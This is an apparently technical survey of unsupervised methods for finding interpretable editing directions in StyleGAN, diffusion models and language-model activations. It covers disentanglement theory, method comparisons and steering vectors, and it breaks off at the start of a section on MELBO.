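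The simplest case is a rotation. Let z₁ set head angle and z₂ set hair lightness, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The new numbers u₁ and u₂ each have variance 1. Because they are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance, they are independent, so u has the same distribution as z. But raising u₁ by 1 both turns the head and darkens the hair, each by 0.71 units.

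With other distributions, a plain rotation would be noticeable. For example, two independent uniform numbers fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. Locatello and colleagues therefore convert each coordinate to a normally distributed one, rotate, and convert back. The point (0.5, 0.84) in the square becomes (0, 0.99) after the first conversion, (−0.70, 0.70) after the rotation, and (0.24, 0.76) after converting back. The new codes fill the square evenly again, but the conversion bends straight lines.

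### What the theorem means for a trained generator

The theorem does not imply that trained generators are entangled. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) notes that the theorem ignores any structure in real data, and that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. That convergence has to come from the architecture, the training procedure or the data, because a generator that uses u fits the images as well as one that uses z. GANSpace and SeFa use more than images, since they analyse the codes or weights of one particular generator, but they can succeed only if training happened to arrange that generator helpfully.

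A rotated code is less of a problem for editing than for reading off coordinates. In the example, a direction that changes only pose still exists, along (1, 1)/√2 in u, and editing only requires finding it. A curved φ is a bigger problem, because then no fixed direction changes only one factor at every point.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods based on variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress and reconstruct images. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. No score that can be computed without labels reliably identified the models with good disentanglement scores. The seed may also matter for StyleGAN, which the study did not test. Many StyleGAN studies analyse a single released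 generator per dataset, so they cannot measure the seed's effect.

### Isometry and non-Gaussian factors

*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) proves that the factors can be recovered if the generator is locally isometric and the factors are non-Gaussian. A locally isometric generator preserves distances between nearby codes, so the recovered factors can differ from the true ones only by a rotation. This rotation can be detected unless the factors are Gaussian. In the paper's experiments, a method that looked for both properties consistently found the correct factors, while ordinary deep autoencoders did not.

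StyleGAN2's path length regularizer pushes towards isometry, but the singular values it is meant to equalize remain unequal, and rotating W does not change its loss. The non-Gaussian condition is also doubtful, because W codes look close to Gaussian after inverting the mapping network's last operation. That operation acts on each coordinate separately, so the non-Gaussianity it adds may have nothing to do with pose or age.

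Approximate isometry may still be useful. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) proves that if the process is close to a local isometry, the data determine the code up to a linear transformation and a small error. Straight, nearly pure directions would then exist, though the result does not identify them. The paper also shows that some other identifiability results (proofs that data determine the factors) fail under arbitrarily small departures from their assumptions.

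Besides their assumptions about the model, all these results require the real process that turns factors into photographs to be nearly isometric. Turning a head by one unit would then have to change the pixels by about the same amount whatever the hairstyle or background, which is unlikely in real portraits.

### Perpendicular effects

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, drop the requirement that all factors change the image equally. They require only that the effects of different factors be perpendicular at every code, along with some technical conditions. They prove that the data then determine the factors, up to their order and the scale on which each is measured, if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. The same holds when the factors are correlated, as long as every combination of their values is possible.

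Their example of a ball on a rectangular field shows why the possible combinations of values matter. One can describe the ball's position by two coordinates, x and y, or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both pairs have perpendicular effects on the position, but only x and y meet the condition, because any x can occur with any y, whereas the greatest possible distance depends on the angle.

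Simon and colleagues tested this by training 720 invertible networks on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. All of the networks fitted the data about equally well. Those trained without a penalty for non-perpendicular effects failed to recover the factors, while those trained with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were correlated. The experiment supports the theorem, but the data were built with perpendicular effects, so it does not show that photographs meet the theorem's conditions.

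The new guarantee is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns arbitrary data, because the guarantee covers only data with perpendicular effects. Simon and colleagues nonetheless present it as a challenge to the theorem. They suggest that their result explains the success of GANs trained with penalties such as OroJaR, but an ordinary StyleGAN has no such penalty. The guarantee also requires that all combinations be possible, so it does not apply where the main argument for the mapping network does, since that argument starts from missing combinations such as long-haired men.

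### Sparse and non-interacting effects

Sparsity can break the rotational symmetry even when the code is Gaussian. Suppose a smile changes 60 pixels and the background colour changes 400 others. A code with one number for each attribute has 460 non-zero entries in its Jacobian. After a 45-degree rotation, both numbers change all 460 pixels, so the Jacobian has 920 non-zero entries. A method that minimises the number of non-zero entries would therefore select the unrotated code.

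*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) proves several guarantees of this kind. They also hold for correlated factors, because they depend on how factors act on the image and not on how often their values occur together. The strictest guarantee requires that no two factors affect the same pixel. A looser one allows overlap, as long as each factor affects some pixels that the other doesn't. Portraits violate even this condition, because turning the head changes every pixel that a smile changes. Some single style channels, such as those for earrings, come closer to having separate effects.

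Matthes and colleagues also require that effects do not interact, so the image is a sum of separate contributions from each factor. The Hessian Penalty encourages this separation. Matthes and colleagues point out that shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects generally break this condition. In portraits, a brighter lamp adds more light to blond hair than to black hair, so lighting and hair colour interact. The effects must also be sufficiently nonlinear, which rules out cases like the linear toy generator.

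*DSReg* (2026) applies the sparsity idea to a Gaussian code, requiring each number in the code to affect a distinct set of outputs. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) notes that such results don't need the factors to be independent if they assume that each observed feature depends on only some of the factors. StyleGAN's training loss does not encourage sparse effects.

### Preferred axes and sparse concept graphs

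An architecture can also break the symmetry by treating certain axes differently from the rest. StyleGAN2 does this in its style space, but there is little of it in W. The evidence that many of the style-space axes match factors comes from experiments rather than a proof.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) assumes sparse connections between concepts instead of sparse effects on pixels. In its model, low-level concepts combine into higher-level ones, as wheels and doors do into cars. Each low-level concept must be the only one that some group of higher-level concepts has in common. For example, cars and bicycles share only wheels if cars have wheels and doors and bicycles have wheels and handlebars. The image must also preserve all information about the concepts, and the low-level concepts must respond in sufficiently different ways to changes in the higher-level ones.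 Under these conditions, a model that fits the data with no more connections than the true model recovers each concept separately.

The proof uses text paired with the images to identify the most abstract concepts, then identifies progressively less abstract ones. It therefore does not cover a StyleGAN trained on images alone, and Kong and colleagues apply it to text-to-image diffusion models. As an example of its limits, they note that a model learns knights and horses as one concept if the two always appear together.

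### When older people wear glasses more often

Most correlations are weaker than the one between knights and horses in Kong and colleagues' example. In face photographs, older people are more likely to wear glasses, but not all do. An age direction that adds glasses could therefore be a mistake or accurately reflect the data.

A small model makes the choice precise. Let age be z₁ and the tendency to wear glasses be 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal numbers. The correlation between age and glasses is 0.6. Two directions both raise age by one unit:

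| Direction in code space | Change in age | Change in tendency to wear glasses |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +0.6 |
| (1, −0.75) | +1 | 0 |

The first direction is correct for showing how older people in the data look on average, and the second for showing the same person older, with nothing else changed.

One can defend the first direction as accurate, because a generator's task is to reproduce the population. It is also the shorter step, so it tends to lead to more probable codes. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) proves a stronger result. If the true factors are correlated and the model's coordinates are independent, the model can match the data only if its coordinates are entangled. In the example, a model that used z₁ only for age and z₂ only for glasses would generate too many young people with glasses. If the factors were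 independent, a disentangled code would fit the data as well as an entangled one.

Träuble and colleagues nevertheless argue against building such correlations into a representation. Foot length and height are correlated, yet people can imagine one changing without the other. A representation that merges them may fail on a population where the correlation differs, such as another age group. Merging attributes is also unfair when a decision should depend on one of them but not on a protected attribute correlated with it.

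The second direction is the right one for photo editing, because a user who asks for an older face has not asked for glasses. A researcher auditing the training data for bias may prefer the first. Which direction is wanted cannot be determined from the images alone. A method limited to perpendicular directions also could not find both the pure age direction and the pure glasses direction, (0, 1), because they are not perpendicular.

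Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to test this in practice. In one dataset of artificial scenes, object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated. The best-scoring of the 180 models trained on it had two latent dimensions that each mixed size and angle, with one following the correlation and the other capturing departures from it. A few labels were enough to separate the factors after training. The theorem does not apply directly to W, because W's distribution is not fixed in advance, but the adversarial loss does not favour the pure direction in W either.

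*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even full supervision cannot put correlated factors into independent parts of a code, and proposes conditional independence as the goal instead. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) also does not aim for independence, and learns factors that give valid images when recombined. Its disentanglement score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80 when one, two or three pairs of factors were correlated, a drop smaller than the variation between training runs.

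### How far different searches agree

If separate searches keep finding the same directions, those directions are less likely to be accidents of one method. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* tested this by training a GAN and a VAE on 246,016 chest CT slices from 1,010 patients and applying Voynov and Babenko's method to both. The searches used two different reconstructor networks, either 32 or 100 directions, and a direction matrix whose columns were either orthonormal or only of unit length.

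Every configuration found the same eight kinds of change: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position, thickness, breast size and position along the body. The changes were not equally well separated, and requiring perpendicular directions made them more entangled. With 100 directions, the more accurate reconstructor gave fewer interpretable directions, so accuracy was again a poor guide to interpretability. The agreement is good evidence that both generators learned these changes. It is weaker evidence that different discovery methods would agree, because the study used only one.

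Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, compared GANSpace, SeFa and LatentCLR on the same StyleGAN2 face generator. They were promoting a fourth method but had no stake in how the other three ranked. They moved 1,000 codes along each direction, correlated the distance moved with seven attribute scores, and scaled the correlations to sum to 1. The table gives the intended attribute's share, followed by the largest share if it belonged to another attribute. A dash means the method had no entry for that attribute.

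| Direction | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.63 | 0.74 | – |
| Age | – | 0.25 (gender 0.48) | 0.38 |
| Smile | 0.01 (age 0.53) | 0.46 | 0.17 (up-down head tilt 0.32) |

No method is best in every test. GANSpace's smile result also differs sharply from Yüksel and colleagues' test, where GANSpace's edit strongly changed the smile score in both directions. The two teams used different measures and may have used different components or layers. Rankings also change with the data. Voynov and Babenko's method, for example, ranked differently on artificial images than on faces.

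The methods agree better on the largest changes. Vali and Bäckström's method fits a connected chain of line segments through the W codes and treats each segment as a direction. With three segments, it found rotation one way, a change of gender, and rotation the other way. GANSpace's first two components also change gender and rotation. As Vali and Bäckström explain, both methods follow the directions in which the codes vary most, so the similar results are weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated criteria would be.

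### Choosing and naming the directions

In all these comparisons, someone first had to decide what each direction does. SeFa's directions for this face generator had no published names, so Vali and Bäckström looked through the first 25, named the useful ones and searched for the best layers. SeFa's scores therefore depend partly on Vali and Bäckström's choices. Their own method shows the user a sequence of faces along the chain, which makes promising directions easier to spot, but the user still has to identify them by eye.

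In the CT study, the first author named each direction from eight animations and checked the names on eight still images. The author had no training in reading medical images, and the researchers acknowledge that an expert might have found more interesting directions. They also left out directions too entangled to have a clear dominant effect, and they had no good metric to replace this judgment.

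A person who chooses and names directions supplies information that the impossibility theorem shows the images may lack. Choosing one of GANSpace's roughly 87,000 combinations of component and layer range takes only the equivalent of 17 yes-or-no answers, whereas InterFaceGAN starts from 20,000 labelled codes per attribute. Choosing well takes more effort, because the person has to look at many images to notice side effects. The person is also limited to the directions that the search returns. If it returns u₁ and u₂ from the rotated example, neither changes pose alone, and calling one of them "pose" hides the change in hair colour.

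## The same search in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by gradually removing noise. During training, a network receives real images mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this four to a thousand times.

Diffusion models have replaced GANs for most image generation, and *RPiAE* (2026) calls them the dominant paradigm for high-quality generation and editing. Many work on a compressed version of the image. *Image Editing Models are Numerical Solvers* (2026) describes recent ones, such as FLUX, that combine this with transformers, the architecture behind language models. GANs are still fast because they need only one pass through the generator. But diffusion models have an advantage in editing photographs because their denoising can run backwards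 almost exactly, which recovers the noise that would generate a real photograph, whereas StyleGAN2 usually reproduces a photograph with visible changes.

The starting noise is a poor substitute for w, so researchers have looked for directions elsewhere. It has as many numbers as the image (196,608 for a 256 × 256 colour image in a model that works directly on pixels), compared with 512 in w. The network also processes a different noisy image at every step, so no single vector determines its activations throughout. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the space of noisy images as warped, so a fixed direction may not have the same effect everywhere.

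### Directions in the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, first considered adding a fixed shift to the predicted noise, and found that it hardly changes the image. Each denoising step computes

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t, D_t = √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε

x_t is the current noisy image, ε is the predicted noise, and α_t is the fraction of the variance that comes from the clean image. P_t is the network's current estimate of the finished image, and D_t adds back the noise that later steps will remove. If α_t is 0.5 and α_{t−1} is 0.5005, raising one value of ε by 1 lowers the first term by 0.7075 and raises the second by 0.7068, so the changes almost cancel. The proof covers a single step, and the small differences could add up over many steps. In Kwon and colleagues' example, however, the final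 image was almost identical to the original.

Kwon and colleagues avoid the cancellation by applying the edit to P_t and leaving D_t unchanged. They also make the edit inside the denoising network instead of in its output. The network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a small grid with many channels and then expands it again. They add a shift Δh to the activations at the narrowest point, the bottleneck, and call the space of these activations h-space.

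Their directions are supervised. They train each shift with CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared space, so that the picture changes the way the text changes from "face" to "smiling face". But the shifts behave like directions in W. The same Δh has the same effect on different faces, scaling it changes the strength of the effect, and a negative scale reverses the effect even though training used only positive scales. Shifts for different attributes can be added. A single Δh averaged over images and denoising steps works nearly as well as separate ones.

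Eighty people compared h-space edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each attribute. They preferred the h-space edits 95% of the time for ordinary face attributes, 77% for churches and 63% for changes outside the training data, such as turning a face into a painting. These edits seldom changed the overall style or surrounding objects, but *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses h-space for artistic style and reports that activations for different artists form separate clusters at every noise level tested.

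*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) searches h-space without text or labels. It applies PCA to the bottleneck activations, as GANSpace does to w, to find directions that work across images. It also computes singular vectors of the denoising network's Jacobian with respect to those activations to find directions specific to each image. Both kinds of direction had clearer effects on faces than random directions did, but the results were harder to interpret on churches and bedrooms. The paper supports these directions with example images, since its main measurements cover only directions found with supervision.

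An h-space code is much larger than w. In the face model, it has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers, at every step. Even so, the image also depends on the starting noise and on the U-Net connections that bypass the bottleneck.

### NoiseCLR: contrastive directions in Stable Diffusion

The h-space studies mostly used models trained on one kind of image. *NoiseCLR* (Dalva and Yanardag, 2023) instead searched for directions in Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image model. Earlier unsupervised work based on the model's geometry had reported only two directions for faces in Stable Diffusion, one for weight and one for gender.

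Stable Diffusion predicts noise from a noisy image and an encoded text prompt. NoiseCLR puts a learned vector d_k in the prompt's place and records how the prediction changes:

Δε_k = ε(x_t, d_k) − ε(x_t, ∅)

Here ∅ is an empty prompt. Training applies a contrastive loss like LatentCLR's to the changes Δε_k. To edit an image, the method adds a multiple of Δε_k to the predicted noise during some denoising steps. Dalva and Yanardag learned 100 directions from 100 unlabelled faces in about seven hours, including directions for age, lipstick and moustaches. Learning only ten directions gave coarser and slightly more entangled edits, much as Voynov and Babenko had found with BigGAN.

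Fifty people rated the edits from 1 to 5. NoiseCLR scored 3.05 for disentanglement, and the best of four other diffusion methods scored 2.73. Dalva and Yanardag also used CLIP to measure how five edits changed five attribute scores:

| Edit | Change in intended score | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | +29.8 | Asian +16.1 |
| Asian | +27.5 | Indian −10.5 |
| Moustache | +48.9 | child −13.2 |
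| Child | +32.8 | Indian −37.7 |
| Lipstick | +11.0 | Indian −8.9 |

The "child" edit changes the ethnicity score more than the child score. It also raises the lipstick score more than the lipstick edit does (11.7 against 11.0). Dalva and Yanardag attribute the effect on ethnicity to biases in Stable Diffusion. They consider the edits disentangled overall, but the table supports this only for some of them, most clearly the moustache edit. Their comparison with GANSpace, SeFa and LatentCLR consists of sample images, so it does not establish whether diffusion directions are as disentangled as StyleGAN's.

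The timing of an edit matters in the same way as the choice of layers does in StyleGAN. Most NoiseCLR edits start halfway through denoising, when the layout is already fixed. Adding eyeglasses requires changing the structure of the face, so that edit has to start earlier.

### SliderSpace: principal components of the output

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, apply PCA to descriptions of the finished images instead of to anything inside the generator. Their method has three steps:

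1. Generate about 5,000 images from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and convert each to a CLIP vector.
2. Compute the principal components v₁, v₂ and so on of these vectors.
3. For each component, train a small add-on to the model's weights, called a low-rank adapter, that moves the image's CLIP vector in that direction.

The loss for adapter i is 1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ), where Δφᵢ is the change the adapter causes in the CLIP vector and vᵢ is its assigned component. The loss is zero when the change points exactly along the component. After training, a user can scale the adapter up or down like a slider.

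Härkönen and colleagues considered the distribution of finished images too complex to analyse directly. SliderSpace avoids this difficulty because CLIP first reduces each image to a description of its content. The sliders therefore also reflect the differences that CLIP's encoding emphasises, and Gandikota and colleagues warn that it may not capture culturally specific or subtle artistic concepts. Replacing CLIP with a face-recognition network gave them finer control over facial features.

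Most of the tests use a fast, distilled version of the text-to-image model SDXL, which tends to produce similar images for the same prompt. In a user study, people judged sets made with three random sliders per image more diverse than the distilled model's own output in 72.4% of comparisons. A general set of 64 sliders lowered the distilled model's FID from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the original SDXL's 11.72. These results show that the sliders restore much of the lost variety, but not whether each slider changes only one factor. Perpendicular components in CLIP space don't guarantee that either, for the same reason that perpendicular directions in W don't.

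### GeoNaviDiff: StyleGAN's controls in a diffusion model

Sun and colleagues take directions from StyleGAN2 instead of searching for them in a diffusion model. Their method, GeoNaviDiff, starts with single style channels that each change one feature, such as a smile. A vision-language model or a person has already removed channels with no clear meaning.

Training then uses three versions of each photograph: the original, StyleGAN2's reconstruction of it, and the same reconstruction with one style channel changed. The method adds the same noise to all three and records their activations in the diffusion model's h-space. The difference between the two reconstructions represents only the edit. Comparing the original with the edited reconstruction would also include StyleGAN2's reconstruction errors, which the diffusion model would learn to copy.

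A network called the Navigator learns to predict the edit from the denoising step, the original photograph's activations and the change in the style channel. One Navigator handles all the chosen channels, whereas Kwon and colleagues train a separate network for each attribute. Editing a new photograph no longer requires generating anything with StyleGAN2.

GeoNaviDiff also applies the edit differently, by rotating the activations towards the edit vector so that their length stays the same. Adding the vector usually changes their length, which can cause visible artefacts because the activations no longer match the scale of other parts of the U-Net. For example, adding a perpendicular edit of length 5 to activations of length 10 gives a length of 11.2, while rotation keeps it at 10. The Navigator predicts a different rotation for each photograph and step, so the edit is no longer one fixed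 direction.

GeoNaviDiff's edited images had an FID of 26.78 on FFHQ faces, compared with 53.91 for Kwon and colleagues' method and 75.74 for the StyleGAN encoder it relies on. GeoNaviDiff also had the lowest FID on animal faces and cars. Stronger edits tend to raise FID, so differences in edit strength could explain part of any gap. Its disentanglement score on faces was 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the next best method. Much of this disentanglement presumably comes from the style channels themselves, which scored 0.75 in the original study of StyleGAN2's style space, though the two tests may have used different attributes.

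### How much is due to StyleGAN's design

In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) write that diffusion models lack clearly defined semantic axes because they build images by gradual denoising instead of directly from a structured vector. They offer this as background and do not test it. Sun and colleagues similarly say that diffusion features have no explicit set of directions for separate factors.

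Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) take the opposite view in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*. They needed adjustable images to study what language models associate with, for example, a trustworthy face. Earlier experiments of this kind with people used StyleGAN and GANSpace, but Cherep and colleagues chose FLUX with SliderSpace because many GANSpace directions are entangled. For each of four subjects, they trained 64 sliders and selected ten by hand for clarity and usefulness, so some of the 54 they rejected may still have been clear.

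These views conflict less than they seem to. SliderSpace shows that one can train good controls for a diffusion model, while Li and colleagues describe what the model's latent space contains before anyone adds controls. SliderSpace and NoiseCLR also use models trained on captioned images, and some of the structure they find may come from the captions. They therefore cannot show that separate factors emerge without labels, as those factors did in StyleGAN.

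The h-space results are stronger evidence against the claim that diffusion models have no semantic axes. The face models in those studies learned from images without captions and had no mapping network, styles or path length regularizer, yet fixed shifts in their activations had consistent effects. PGGAN and BigGAN also have usable directions without a mapping network. Such directions therefore do not require StyleGAN's design.

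StyleGAN's contribution seems to be that its directions are easier to find and use. A StyleGAN editor works with one vector of 512 numbers, and some individual style channels control a single feature. In h-space, the activations are larger and change at every step, and the directions found without supervision were harder to interpret on churches and bedrooms than on faces. Sun and colleagues imported StyleGAN2's channels, which suggests that they found no equally good set in the diffusion model.

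A diffusion model can also have a compact code. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, 2022) gives a diffusion model a small additional code that captures the meaning of an image, and trains a second diffusion model to generate such codes. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen, 2026) conditions generation on features from a network trained without labels, and reports promising smoothness and disentanglement along directions in that feature space. That work is preliminary, but it suggests that a compact code matters more than adversarial training. Testing this properly would require training a GAN and a diffusion model on the same images, each with and without such a code, and applying the same search to all four models.

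## Finding steering directions in language models without labels

Researchers edit language models much as they edit StyleGAN images, by adding a fixed vector to the network's activations. They usually compute this vector from labelled examples. Since 2023, they have also searched for vectors without labels, by using principal components or singular vectors, or by training a vector for its effect on the model. Others had already used these methods with image generators.

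### The residual stream and the labelled recipe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token by a vector, which has 5,120 numbers in Qwen3-14B, an open model. Each layer in turn adds its output to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

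A steering vector v is a vector added to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour:

h′ = h + αv

This has the same form as the image edit w + αn. But a StyleGAN image has a single code w, whereas every token in a text has its own h, which changes from layer to layer. Most methods add the same v to every token's h at one layer.

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes the work that introduced the term. In that work, researchers first optimized a separate vector for each sentence, so that adding it made the model produce that sentence. To steer towards positive sentiment, they subtracted the average vector for negative Yelp reviews from the average for positive ones. Radford and colleagues had done similar arithmetic with the codes for faces.

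The usual recipe now skips the optimization and averages the model's own activations (the values of h as it reads a text). *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) gives it as

v = mean(activations on positive examples) − mean(activations on negative examples)

The best-known version is contrastive activation addition. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, each training example is a question with two answers, one that matches the target behaviour and one that does not. The model processes the question once with each answer, and the average difference between the two sets of activations is the steering vector. These vectors work better for some behaviours and inputs than for others. The method also shares a limitation with InterFaceGAN, in that someone must first choose what to look for and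 collect examples of it.

### Principal components of activations

*Representation Engineering* (2023) applies PCA to language models. To find a direction for a concept, such as truthfulness, it uses three steps:

1. Insert various texts into a template that asks how much of the concept each one contains.
2. Record the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer.
3. Subtract these activations in pairs, apply PCA to the differences and keep the first component.

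Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough to find a direction. Subtracting the model's activations in pairs removes whatever the two texts have in common. For a behaviour such as honesty, each pair is the same text under two instructions, one that calls for the behaviour and one that does not.

In that case, the method reverses the sign of every second difference. Suppose four pairs give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The behaviour corresponds to the first number, which is always 2. But PCA first subtracts the average, (2, 0), so it would find only the variation in the second number. Reversing every second difference gives (2, 1), (−2, 1), (2, 1) and (−2, 1). The average is now (0, 1), and subtracting it leaves variation only in the first number.

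The first component is then the direction the labelled recipe would give. The researchers call the method unsupervised because nobody labels each text, but the template or instructions still name the concept, so the method, unlike GANSpace, cannot find a direction that nobody thought to look for. The researchers also found that a fixed vector steered less well than one recomputed for each input from two opposing prompts.

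Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used PCA to find the direction. They asked three chat models to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five versions of the instructions for each character, giving 1,200 answers per character. Another language model removed answers that did not fit the character. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the remaining answers, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. They then applied PCA to these vectors.

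Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance. The first had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The model's ordinary assistant persona was close to the consultants and reviewers, so Lu and colleagues interpreted the component as similarity to the assistant. The characters' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components were less similar across models, and Gemma's third was nearly perpendicular to those of the other two models.

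Lu and colleagues also computed a labelled direction by subtracting the average character vector from the average assistant activation. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 in every model, so PCA nearly recovered the labelled direction without using the assistant's activations. A different list of characters could still have produced different components. Lu and colleagues recommend the labelled direction to other researchers because the first component may not match it in every model.

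Steering confirmed that the labelled direction affects behaviour. When asked to play an economist, Qwen3-32B normally responded that it was a language model built by Alibaba. When steered away from the assistant end of this direction, it responded that it was born in São Paulo.

The direction varies with context. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed the labelled version separately in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two runs in English.

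*Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), the closest counterpart to GANSpace, finds directions from variation in the model's own output. The method generates 30 answers to one prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ. It averages the second-to-last layer's activations over each answer and applies PCA to the 30 averages. For each of the first two components, it generates text with the component added and with it subtracted, and a second language model names the difference in one word, such as "formality". Unlike GANSpace's components, which apply to every image, these are specific to a single prompt.

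To test whether people would want these controls, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight people which style sliders they would like for each of 20 prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the components matched a request. PCA on numerical summaries of the finished texts, with the same naming step, gave only 38.4%, so the activations contain information about style that this simpler method misses. However, the matching was lenient enough to count "sarcasm" and "cynicism" as the same style.

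The result also depends on the model. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the components matched, because the largest variation was in formatting rather than style. This is a general limitation of PCA, since the largest variation in the data may not be the variation people care about. In preliminary tests, the components also steered less strongly than labelled vectors.

### Singular vectors between layers

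SeFa finds the directions that a weight matrix stretches most. No single weight matrix connects an early layer of a language model to a late one, so the counterpart of SeFa uses a Jacobian J, which describes how a small vector added at a source layer changes the activations at a later target layer. To first order, the leading right singular vectors of J are the source-layer directions with the largest effect on the target layer. J depends on the prompt, just as an image generator's Jacobian depends on its input.

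Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, call this method Power Steering. The name comes from power iteration, a standard way to find the leading singular vector:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Jv, then multiply the result by Jᵀ to get JᵀJv.
3. Divide by the length and repeat from step 2.

In the toy generator from the introduction, JᵀJ has rows (52, 36) and (36, 73). Starting from (1, 0), the first round gives (0.82, 0.57), the second (0.66, 0.75) and the third (0.62, 0.79). The vector approaches (0.6, 0.8), the direction that turns the head. Each round multiplies the component along this direction by 10² = 100 and the component along the other singular vector by 5² = 25, so the second component shrinks fourfold relative to the first.

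Automatic differentiation computes both products without constructing J. To find several singular vectors at once, the method starts with several perpendicular vectors and makes them perpendicular again after each round. About five rounds are enough, which takes roughly 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers. *Power Steering*, Ayyub's earlier account of the method, reports finding the top 12 vectors for every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B in about half an hour, using one prompt and eight GPUs.

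Ayyub tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without chat training, using short arithmetic problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?". The prompt included examples that gave the answer immediately. The model did the same and was right about 6% of the time. After searching 378 pairs of layers, Ayyub found a vector that raised accuracy to 90%. With this vector, the model worked out a and b before multiplying them.

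The table shows how this vector, from source layer 7 and target layer 25, and another from layers 9 and 18 performed on further problems:

| Steering vector | Problems like those in the search | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Harder word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Layers 7 and 25 | 80.0% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 94.4% | 68.0% |
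| Layers 9 and 18 | 82.5% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 54.0% |

Both vectors helped the model with new problems in the same format but made it worse at harder word problems. Ayyub suggests that the steering strength, tuned on the short problems, may have been wrong for the longer ones. The vectors probably changed how the model approached the format. They did not teach it arithmetic, since it could already multiply two given numbers correctly 97.5% of the time.

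Finding the singular vectors requires no labels, but Ayyub needed the correct answers to pick out the best ones. The size of the effect would not have been enough to identify them, since the successful vector ranked second for its pair of layers and Ayyub classed the first as a bad one. In the larger Qwen3-8B, lower-ranked vectors also sometimes changed the model's predictions more than the top one did. On stories and code, most vectors changed only tone or formatting.

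Other researchers use the Jacobian from a layer to the model's output. *an exploration of the j lens* treats its singular vectors as steering vectors, ordered by how much they affect the next-token scores. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a modified Jacobian that treats the network's nonlinear parts as fixed for a given input, and translates its singular vectors into words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words included "Bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

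These methods rely on a first-order approximation, which describes only small changes, but steering needs a change large enough to notice. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested the approximation in 19 language models. For each of 300 words, the researchers used the Jacobian, averaged over prompts, to compute a direction that should make the model more likely to produce that word. In 18 of the models, adding this direction halfway through the network made the word the top choice among 1,500 candidates at least 92% of the time. The predicted and measured effects on all the other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70. The approximation is therefore useful at practical steering strengths but far from exact.

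### MELBO: training a vector for its effect

Andrew Mack introduced MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", in April 2024. It trains a vector θ at an early layer to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible:

maximize Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = R

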